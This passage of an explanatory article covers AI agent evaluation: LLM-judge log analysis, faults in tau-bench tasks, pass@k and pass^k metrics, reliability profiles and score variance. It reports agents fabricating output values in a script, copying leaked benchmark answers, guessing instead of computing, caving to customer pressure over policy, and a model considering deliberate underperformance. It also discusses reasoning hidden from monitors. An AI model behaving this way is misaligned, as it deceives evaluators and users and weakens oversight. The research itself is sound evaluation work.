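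Judges also do worse when they must follow a long series of actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 coding runs. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had used up its resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action from start to finish.

Searching for typical phrases can sometimes classify runs more accurately than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined whether agents that had failed a task admitted it or claimed success. A phrase-search program matched the human labels on 91.5% of 200 runs, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. The sample favoured the program because it left out runs that the program had found ambiguous. Still, closing messages are formulaic enough for a phrase search to work, unlike refusals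 in the middle of a hacking challenge.

### From labels to outcomes

To see how a label relates to success, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how common it is in successful and failed runs. If cheating occurs almost only in failed runs, it can't have raised the score much. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, the rubric may be wrong.

The *risk ratio* is the success rate of runs with the label divided by the success rate of runs without it. In the customer-service example, 3 of the 5 runs with a broken rule succeeded (60%), as did 8 of the 15 other runs (53%). The risk ratio is 1.1, which means that runs with a broken rule succeeded slightly more often, but 20 runs are far too few to conclude anything from that.

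### Faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied the procedure to the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent changes and cancels bookings under a company policy. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using the simple scaffold from Sierra, the benchmark's developer. They wanted to know how many failures the benchmark itself caused.

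The researchers began with tasks that had a success rate below 5% across all agents and tasks on which stronger models did relatively badly. Reading those runs helped them write a rubric for failed runs, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied through Docent. Each model first checked whether the agent broke the written policy or ignored what the customer wanted. If the agent did neither, the model looked for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or the database, or for an instruction with more than one reasonable reading. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

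They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation for which the customer has no qualifying reason |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer objects to a "wasted" certificate, but nothing defines the word |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The key and the database give different dates of birth |

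The judges were useful for finding candidates, but people still had to check their labels. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones (66% precision, 92% recall), so accepting its labels unchecked would have removed 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the faulty ones (73% precision, 96% recall). Human reviewers did not fully agree either. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25.

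Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance that an agent succeeds in all five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

The size of the rise depends heavily on which tasks they removed. If all 50 tasks average 20.8% and the remaining 25 average 40.0%, the removed ones must average 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would have nearly doubled the average, even if the tasks were just hard. Removing half the tasks could raise the average to at most 41.6%, if every removed task scored zero. The search started from tasks that almost no agent solved, so the doubling alone is not evidence of faults.

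The evidence against each task is the specific fault documented for it. An agent that follows the policy can't match an answer key that breaks it, so faulty tasks should produce scores near zero. Removing only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged still has a large effect. The other 30 average between 33.3% and 34.7%, at least 12 points above the original figure.

Even so, 40% may overestimate what the agents can do. The rubric applies only to failed runs, so it can't reveal tasks that let a bad run pass. Removing those tasks would lower the score. The agents might also do worse on repaired versions of the 25 faulty tasks than on the 25 sound ones. Evaluators would have to repair the tasks and run the agents again to find out.

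### Agents that give in to customers

Kirgis and colleagues also used the same logs to study how agents respond to pressure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A judge counted the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The judge counted a violation only if the customer had pressed for that result beforehand, which excludes the agent's unprompted mistakes.

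Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An improper refund changes the database, so a run that includes one will usually fail, but the benchmark penalises that run no more than a harmless failure.

Kirgis and colleagues expect agents that give in easily to do catastrophically badly with real customers. Thirteen tasks are a narrow basis for that prediction, and results in practice would depend on how many customers push the agent and how skilfully. But the comparison gives an airline a reason to choose between two models with equal scores.

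### The logs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on a larger scale, with GPT-5 as the judge. Their main analysis covers 1,634 runs on three benchmarks, which test web research (AssistantBench), scientific programming (SciCode) and reproducibility (CORE-Bench).

| Label | Benchmark | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental barrier | AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
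| | SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| | CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| Broke an instruction | AssistantBench | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| | SciCode | 10.5% | 0% |
| | CORE-Bench | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| Tool-use failure | AssistantBench | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| | SciCode | 97.7% | 100% |
| | CORE-Bench | 89.7% | 83.9% |

An environmental barrier is an obstacle such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing software package. Kapoor and colleagues report that these barriers occurred in roughly 40% of failed tasks, and more often on AssistantBench. In more than 60% of failures on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction, for example by giving text where the task required a number. Agents solved so few SciCode tasks that, in their table, Kapoor and colleagues count a SciCode run as successful if it passed at least one subtask.

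Almost all runs on SciCode and CORE-Bench had tool-use failures, whether or not the run succeeded, so these failures do little to explain why a run failed. The large gap for environmental barriers on AssistantBench is also hard to interpret, because the rubric there applies the label only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs are very unlikely to succeed.

The analysis also found that some agents took shortcuts. In eight cases, agents on AssistantBench found the answer to their task in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. GPT-4.1 found an answer but decided to solve the task properly instead of using it. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 could not get a script to run, so it edited the file to insert invented values. An o4-mini agent skipped the computation and guessed the result from general knowledge.

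The most consequential discovery concerned τ-bench, whose official repository includes a scaffold that gives the agent a few worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues found from the logs that these examples came from the test set, which they could not have learned from the scores alone. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold, and they discarded all the results.

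Other labels recorded good habits. In the paper's detailed results, runs in which the agent corrected an earlier mistake succeeded 1.47 times as often as other runs on AssistantBench, 1.54 times as often on SciCode and 2.97 times as often on CORE-Bench, although the paper's summary gives a range of 1.5 to 4. Runs in which the agent checked its work, for instance with its own test, succeeded 1.13 to 1.87 times as often as other runs.

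For each of three benchmarks, people checked one type of label by reading 31 to 49 flagged runs. Precision was 87% for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% for the same label on τ-bench, and 100% for checking work on CORE-Bench. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall, because finding missed cases would have meant reading many long, unflagged logs. The frequencies in the table could therefore be too low as well as too high.

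### Why these links are not causes

Easy tasks may give agents more chances to recover, so a risk ratio of 2.97 doesn't mean that teaching an agent to correct its mistakes would triple its success rate. Suppose the agent in the customer-service example reads the order back to the customer in all ten runs of tasks A and B and in none of the runs of C and D. It succeeds in 9 of 10 runs with this check and in 2 of 10 without it, a risk ratio of 4.5. But A and B are also the easier tasks, and no task has runs both with and without the check to compare. Differences between models cause the same problem, since a stronger model may correct itself more often and also succeed more often for other reasons.

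The rubric's definition of self-correction adds to this. A run gets the label only if the agent made a mistake and overcame it, so the comparison group includes all the runs in which the agent got stuck. Those runs would succeed less often even if the habit of trying again made no difference.

An agent that fails when a package is missing might have succeeded with the package installed, or it might have failed at the next step. To find out, Kapoor and colleagues would have had to save the state of the run at each failure, correct the error and let the agent continue, which was beyond their budget.

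For large samples, Kirgis and colleagues recommend using statistical models to adjust for known differences between tasks and between language models. The adjustment can't cover unrecorded differences, so they advise against causal claims without an experiment. The simplest experiment is to remove the suspected cause and run the agents again. When Transluce installed missing Python packages in a cybersecurity test, performance rose by 10%.

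Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task is an improvement that takes less work, and it keeps the task's difficulty constant. Transluce describes this approach in an example about why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench. Its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* attributes the difference to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. This is plausible, but some of the runs that timed out would have failed anyway. Rerunning them with a longer time limit, as in the Terminal-Bench audit, would show how many.

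### Is log analysis worth the trouble?

Building better benchmarks would reduce the number of faults, but developers would still need some way to find the rest. The faults in τ-bench, a widely used test, remained until people read the logs. Critics can reply that most of these problems are faults in benchmarks and that better construction is the remedy. The τ-bench study gives them some support, since a careful developer could have corrected all 25 tasks before publication. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it works in practice, because as tasks get longer and more open, agents find solutions that nobody planned for, including new shortcuts.

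Another objection is that only outcomes matter, since reaching the goal by an unexpected route is also an ability and separate tests can measure safety. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a score based on copied answers predicts little. The objection is stronger when the test closely resembles the real work and the grader checks everything the user cares about, but few agent benchmarks meet both conditions.

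The most serious objection to log analysis is that it relies on language models with long rubrics as judges, which may reintroduce the errors of automatic grading, so the judges need to be evaluated too. Log analysis also costs money that could pay for more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can analyse logs competently even if it performs poorly as an agent. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs.

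The evidence on judges is mixed. GPT-5's 12 false alarms on τ-bench came from this kind of reading. Results are worse when the design of the evaluation is also automated, as Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They asked coding assistants to design and write evaluations for 20 agents. The assistants planned thoughtful rubrics but then wrote programs that just counted keywords. Only 17.5% of the evaluations ran and produced meaningful results at the first attempt. With written guidance on evaluation methods, the figure rose to 65%.

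Human labels, which are meant to be the final check on a judge, also have limits. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) doubt that people are the obvious standard for long coding runs, because applying a rubric of several pages to such a log is exhausting. In their informal trials, a judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. They don't treat these small trials as conclusive, but the figures in *AlphaDiana* suggest the same thing.

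The objection matters less when the judge is only used to find problems, because people can check what it finds and its mistakes waste little more than time. Once the judge had pointed to the leaked examples in τ-bench, anyone could open the file and compare it with the test set. The objection matters more when the judge's labels are counted to produce a result such as "40% of failures involved an environmental barrier", because its errors then directly affect the figure. The judge needs both high precision and high recall for such a figure, which may not be worth publishing at all if the label is as vague as "wrong reasoning".

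### When the reasoning is missing

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the most informative part of a log. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intentions tend to appear there before they show in its actions. In one test, OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose but then answered honestly, so a reader could learn this only from its reasoning.

Evaluators are losing some of this evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to.

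When a model writes down less of its reasoning, the judge will miss more cases of behavior defined by intention, such as deliberate underperformance or awareness of a test. Labels based on actions, such as time-outs, missing tools and wrong refunds, are largely unaffected. Suppose two generations of a model both underperform on purpose in 20% of runs, but the judge's recall falls from 80% to 40% because the newer one writes less down. If there were no false alarms, the judge would flag 16% of the older model's runs and 8% of the newer one's, and the newer model would appear to have improved.

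Ordinary validation would not reveal the drop in recall, because the people who check the judge read the same log and miss the same cases. Evaluators can partly address this by instructing a model to underperform in some runs and counting how many of those runs the judge flags. This may still overestimate recall, because a model told to underperform may do so more openly than one that underperforms without being told to.

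## Combining runs into task scores and benchmark scores

After grading the runs and correcting any faults they found by reading the logs, evaluators have a count of successes for each task. From the counts in the customer-service example, they can correctly report a score of 35%, 55% or 72.5%, depending on what they want to measure.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

With *p*ᵢ again as the true success rate on task *i* and *M* as the number of tasks, the three usual metrics are:

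- pass@1 = (1/*M*) Σ *p*ᵢ, the chance that a single run succeeds.
- pass@k = (1/*M*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*], the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds.
- pass^k = (1/*M*) Σ *p*ᵢ^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed.

All three are equal when *k* is 1. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails. If the agent always succeeds on A and never on D, pass@k can't exceed 75% and pass^k can't fall below 25%, however large *k* is. Anthropic's guide says that pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches 0% by *k* = 10, which holds for a task with a middling success rate but not for a test set that includes tasks like A and D.

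Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it and pass@k from *c* successes in *n* runs of a task:

pass@k: 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

pass^k: (*c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

Here "*n* choose *k*" is the number of different groups of *k* runs in a set of *n* runs. Five runs contain 10 groups of three. On task B, which had one failure, 4 of the 10 groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. On task C, one group consists of the three failures and the other nine include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 90%.

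| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| C | 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 55% | 72.5% | 35% |

These estimates are unbiased, so their averages over many repetitions of the whole test would approach the true values. A single estimate can still be far from the true value.

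A common shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power *k*. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online guide, gives (*c*/*n*)^*k* as the formula for pass^k. In the example, this gives 51.2% for task B and 6.4% for task C, which raises the average from 35% to 39.4%. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing three runs and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same success can count two or three times. That is why task C scores above zero even though only two of its runs succeeded.

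Milletarì and Kundu explain the bias through the shape of the power function. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and two evaluators observe 0.4 and 0.6. Their errors cancel in pass@1, but cubing the rates gives 0.064 and 0.216, which average 0.14 instead of the correct 0.5³ = 0.125, because the overestimate adds more than the underestimate subtracts. The bias is small with many runs. In the guide's example of 70 successes in 100 runs, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased formula gives 33.9%. The shortcut for pass@k underestimates instead, giving 69.4% rather than 72.5% in the customer-service example.

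The formulas also require *n* to be a number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that when software counts unit tests instead, failed programs can get high scores. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests has failed, but with *n* = 10 and *c* = 4 the formula gives it a pass@5 of 97.6%. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a pass@5 of 100%.

### Why each task needs its own calculation

pass^k and pass@k are calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Averaging the success rates first would give the four tasks a pass^3 of 0.55³, or 16.6%, instead of the correct 35%, and a pass@3 of 90.9% instead of 72.5%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that pass^k is always at least as high as the average success rate to the power *k*. The two are equal only if every task has the same success rate.

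In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. The first always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest. The second agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Same 60% of tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 93.6% |
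| pass^3 | 60% | 21.6% |

Real agents fall in between. Li and colleagues found that on the Thinkingbox benchmark, Claude Opus 5's score drops 19 points from pass@1 to pass^20, while Kimi-K3's drops 40. Claude Opus 5 is therefore closer to the agent with a fixed set of solved tasks.

Calculating pass@k and pass^k from the average success rate, as if every task were equally likely to succeed, can give values far from the measured ones. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had models play 119 Chinese chess positions in which the side to move can force a win, three times each, against a strong chess program. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games. It won at least one game on 46 positions (a pass@3 of 38.7%) and all three on 7 (a pass^3 of 5.9%). If its chance of winning had been 22.1% on every position, the expected pass@3 would have been 52.7% and the expected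 pass^3 1.1%.

Gemini won once on 20 positions, twice on 19 and three times on 7. These counts are almost exactly what one would expect if it had an even chance of winning on about 53 positions and no chance on the other 66. Three games per position are too few to rule out a more gradual spread, but the average win rate of 22.1% is probably close to Gemini's real chance of winning on only a few of the positions.

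The average rate to the power *k* is the chance that an agent completes *k* requests in a row when each is a fresh random draw from the tasks. For three requests drawn from the four tasks, that chance is 0.55³, or 16.6%. pass^3 is higher because it repeats one request three times, and an agent that succeeds once on a task is more likely to succeed on it again. The *Pass@k vs Pass^k* guide interprets pass^3 as the chance that an agent completes three consecutive rebooking requests, which is right if all three customers want the same thing.

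### Which metric suits which use

pass@1 suits an agent that gets one attempt at each request, which is how most customers and many programmers use one. It also gives the expected number of failures. Both of the 60% agents would fail about 400 of 1,000 customers if requests arrived in the same proportions as in the test.

pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a success among several attempts. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of *k* attempts, chosen by an "oracle" that already knows the tests. Without the oracle, much of the benefit can disappear. Codex-S, a further-trained version of their model, solved 37.7% of the programming problems with one attempt and 77.5% when any of 100 attempts could count. When they instead submitted the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A company that plans to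 let an agent retry should therefore test the agent together with the method for choosing among its attempts.

pass^k suits repeated work where people expect the same request to succeed every time. Its main use is to compare agents, because as a forecast it soon becomes uninformative. Even an agent with a 99% success rate would have a chance of only about 0.004% of handling 1,000 identical requests without a failure.

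The difference between the two 60% agents matters because a company would handle their failures differently. With the first agent, the company can find out which requests fail and send them to its staff, and the agent will handle the rest correctly. With the second agent, dividing the requests this way wouldn't help, but retrying would if the company could reliably detect failures. In customer service, a retry may still come too late, because a refund to the wrong customer is hard to take back.

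Anthropic also distinguishes test sets by purpose. Developers use a capability set to look for progress on tasks that are still difficult for the agent. A regression set contains tasks that the agent should already handle, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Developers can use pass@k to detect the first signs of a new ability in a capability set, while pass^k is a natural choice for a regression set.

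The ranking of two agents by pass@*k* can depend on *k*. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with two sets of success rates on three problems. The first set is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. At *k* = 1, the first set leads by 53% to 13%. At *k* = 20, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because 20 attempts often include a success when the rate is 0.05 but almost never when it is 0.001.

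The best settings also depend on *k*. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. For one of their models, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. If each metric is reported at its best temperature, the two scores come from differently configured agents.

### Weights and levels of averaging

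To calculate a benchmark score, evaluators usually average the scores of each task's runs, then the task scores within each scenario (an area of work such as retail or travel booking), and finally the scenario scores.

If every task has the same number of runs, averaging all runs gives the same pass@1 as averaging the task scores. If the numbers differ, the two averages may differ. Suppose an evaluator runs task D another 15 times in the hope of seeing a success, and all 15 runs fail. The average over all runs is now 31% (11 successes in 35 runs), although the agent hasn't changed. The average of the four task scores is still 55%.

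Scenarios of different sizes raise a similar problem. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its overall score is 53% if every task counts equally and 48% if both scenarios count equally. Weighting tasks equally favours agents that are good at the scenarios with the most tasks, while weighting scenarios equally gives a task in a small scenario more influence on the total than a task in a large one.

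Neither choice matches the work of a particular company. If half of the shop's customers want to cancel an order (task A), 30% want a simple refund (B), 15% face the choice in task C and 5% need an address corrected (D), the agent's expected success rate is

0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.05 × 0% = 80%.

The shop could use the frequency-weighted 80% to plan its staffing. A developer who wants to improve the agent would learn more from the equally weighted 55%, because the failures on C and D lower it more. Weighting by frequency also gives too little weight to rare requests where failure has serious consequences. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the choice of tasks and the mix of difficulties can change both the ranking of agents and the decision to deploy one, so a score should be published with its weights.

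### A better average with 126 lower task scores

Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox to compare the original open model Qwen-3.8-27b (the base version) with a version that had gone through reinforcement fine-tuning. This training rewards a model for successful attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely.

| Scenario | Tasks | Base pass@1 | Fine-tuned pass@1 | Tasks improved | Tasks degraded | No change |
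|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 104 | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Car insurance | 100 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Consulting firm support | 101 | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Retail | 98 | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 37 |
| Banking support | 104 | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 7 |
| All tasks | 507 | 51.7% | 60.8% | 291 | 126 | 90 |

The average rose in every scenario, but the fine-tuned model had a lower success rate on 126 tasks, a quarter of the total. Even in banking support, where it gained most, its success rate fell on 28 tasks. A company whose customers mostly make those 28 requests would be worse off with the fine-tuned model.

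Some of these declines are only noise, because a task whose true rate hasn't changed will look worse about as often as it looks better. Milletarì and Kundu found 164 tasks with changes too large to attribute easily to chance, whereas about 25 would be expected if the training had changed nothing. They don't say how many of the 164 were declines, so 126 is probably too high a count of tasks that really got worse. An evaluator who finds such a decline on an important task can rerun that task before deciding on the upgrade.

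The improvement also depends on the metric. It was about nine points at pass@1, but at pass@5 the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically clear, and at pass@20 their scores were almost the same. pass^5 and pass^20 improved more noticeably. For example, if training raises the success rate on a single task from 0.5 to 0.7, pass@1 gains 20 points, but pass@5 only rises from 96.9% to 99.8% because the base model already succeeds within five attempts almost every time. pass^5 rises from 3.1% to 16.8%.

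Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The counts support this, since both versions failed every run on 35 tasks. But pass@20 is an average over all 507 tasks, so a few newly solved tasks would barely change it, and Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that there may be some. The gain in consistency is useful to the owner of a customer-service agent either way, but these results are much less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether training taught the model something new.

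### A reliability profile

An alternative to a single score is a profile, which reports several properties separately. Rabanser and colleagues took theirs from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how a system fails. It has four dimensions and twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
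| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, relative to normal success |
| | Environment | The same, with changed data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | The same, with reworded instructions |
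| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close the stated confidence comes to each result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are |

The formula for outcome consistency is

(1/*M*) Σ (2*p̂*ᵢ − 1)²,

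where *p̂*ᵢ is the observed success rate on task *i*. A task scores 1 if all runs agree and 0 if half of them succeed. In the customer-service example, A scores 1, B 0.36, C 0.04 and D 1, so the average is 0.60. Task D gets full marks because the agent fails it every time. The metric deliberately ignores whether the repeated result is good, and readers need the success rate next to it.

According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's updated results page, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs received the same score as two. The corrected formula describes only the runs that took place. For an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task, the score would average 0.2 with five runs per task and approach 0 as the number of runs grows. Evaluators should therefore compare consistency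 scores only between agents with the same number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which an earlier audit had found no errors. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, altered data formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

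Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy across 24 months of model releases. They define overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the 15 agents on the results page, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

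Accuracy and reliability scores are not directly comparable, however, because the lowest reliability score is already 0.69, which leaves less room for improvement. The most accurate agent covers 76% of the distance from the lowest accuracy to a perfect score, and the most reliable agent covers 58% of the corresponding distance in reliability. By that measure reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores. The results also come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each.

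The individual metrics are more informative than the total. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 means its confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance, so a company could hardly use that confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person. Many agents handle failing tools well but are more sensitive to rewording, with prompt scores between 0.76 and 0.96. The least accurate agent ranks fifth on outcome consistency because it fails so consistently.

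Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be reliable anyway, which would make the profile redundant. Below that level, two agents can have the same accuracy and fail in very different ways, as the two 60% agents do.

### Should there be one overall score?

The practical argument for a composite score is that a buyer who needs one agent has to rank the candidates somehow. If evaluators publish twelve scores without a total, each reader has to weigh them informally, and sellers can advertise whichever score favours their product. If evaluators publish a formula for combining the scores, readers can at least criticise it.

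The objection to a combined score is that its weights contain value judgements, which readers of a ranking rarely see. Even equal weights involve a judgement. In Princeton's overall score, a gain of 0.1 in robustness offsets a loss of 0.1 in consistency, a trade-off few companies would have chosen themselves. The agent with the highest overall reliability leads on predictability, but another leads on consistency and an agent with only 50.3% accuracy leads on robustness, so different weights could put any of them first.

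Some properties are desirable only in certain jobs. An auditor may want an agent to follow the same steps every time, while a user who wants new ideas would prefer variety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the consistency of actions when variety is useful.

Averages are least suitable for measuring rare, serious harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average, so Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a condition an agent must meet before its other scores matter.

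Companies can extend this approach to other properties by setting minimum values and then ranking the remaining agents by one metric. Suppose the shop requires a compliance score of at least 0.97 and a prompt score of at least 0.85. Two of the 15 agents qualify, and the shop would choose the one with 80.0% accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability is excluded because its prompt score is 0.84. A difference of 0.01 may well be noise, so a strict cut-off can be as arbitrary as a weight. But with a cut-off, the shop can see which requirement excluded the agent and reconsider that requirement.

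### The accuracy-cost frontier

When the main trade-off is between success and money, evaluators can avoid choosing weights by plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the *accuracy-cost frontier* if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Four invented agents illustrate this:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per run | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
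| P | 55% | $0.20 | Yes |
| Q | 62% | $0.90 | Yes |
| R | 58% | $1.10 | No, because Q is cheaper and more accurate |
| S | 70% | $2.50 | Yes |

A buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to choose R. The choice between the other three depends on how much a failure costs. Moving from P to Q costs $0.70 more per run and prevents 7 failures in 100 runs, which works out to $10 per failure prevented. Moving from Q to S costs $20 per failure prevented. If a failed request costs the shop $15 in staff time, it should choose Q. At $5 it should choose P, and at $25 it should choose S. The evaluator doesn't need to know the cost of a failure, because each buyer can supply their own figure.

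The cost reported with a score must cover everything needed to get that score. A pass@3 score may require three runs and a way of checking them, so plotting it against the cost of one run would make the agent look cheaper than it is.

A frontier can also go out of date. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard website, *HAL*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench once it ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The team has paused adding new models, so a buyer would need current results and prices to draw a useful frontier.

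With more criteria, the frontier excludes fewer agents. Only three of the 15 agents on Princeton's reliability page are on the frontier for accuracy and overall reliability. If accuracy and the four dimensions of reliability count separately, six agents are on the frontier, including the one with 50.3% accuracy. A buyer would still have to decide how much weight to give that agent's robustness.

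## Why identical runs differ and how uncertain a score is

If the evaluators in the customer-service example repeated the whole test with the same agent and tasks, the number of successful runs would probably change, for example from 11 of 20 to 9 or 13. Evaluators need to know how large such differences can be before they conclude that one agent is better than another.

### Where the randomness comes from

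The most obvious reason identical runs differ is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws the next token according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory should make all runs identical.

Identical runs can differ because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A server may change the order depending on its hardware or on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the software selects.

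One different token can change the rest of the run, because the model reads its own earlier output. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the model DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, a simple scaffold. The median first difference came at token 5 with the usual temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0. Runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one of their examples, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, the part of the Django web framework that divides lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. This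 doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure, since any two runs that end differently must first differ somewhere.

The rest of the system also makes runs differ. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list ambiguous instructions, faulty tools, slow or unstable services, rules for retries and time-outs, and approximate answer matching as sources of variation. A simulated customer can also reveal a fact early in one run and late in another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the scaffold versions and model names in their experiments but could not control the provider's software, load or routing.

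Graders differ in how much variation they add to scores. Evaluators can measure this by grading the same finished run several times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did something similar when they rescored programs that agents had written, and the scores changed by only about 0.0002. Scores from different runs of the same agent typically varied by about 50 times as much, so nearly all of the variation came from the agents' work. Language-model judges can be less consistent, and replacing the judge can shift results in one direction. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, with one run from each model in every pair. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of those cases each judge preferred its own model family. Repeating the grading with the same judge would not reveal such a bias.

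### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most papers report a single pass, so the score they report could have fallen anywhere in a similar range.

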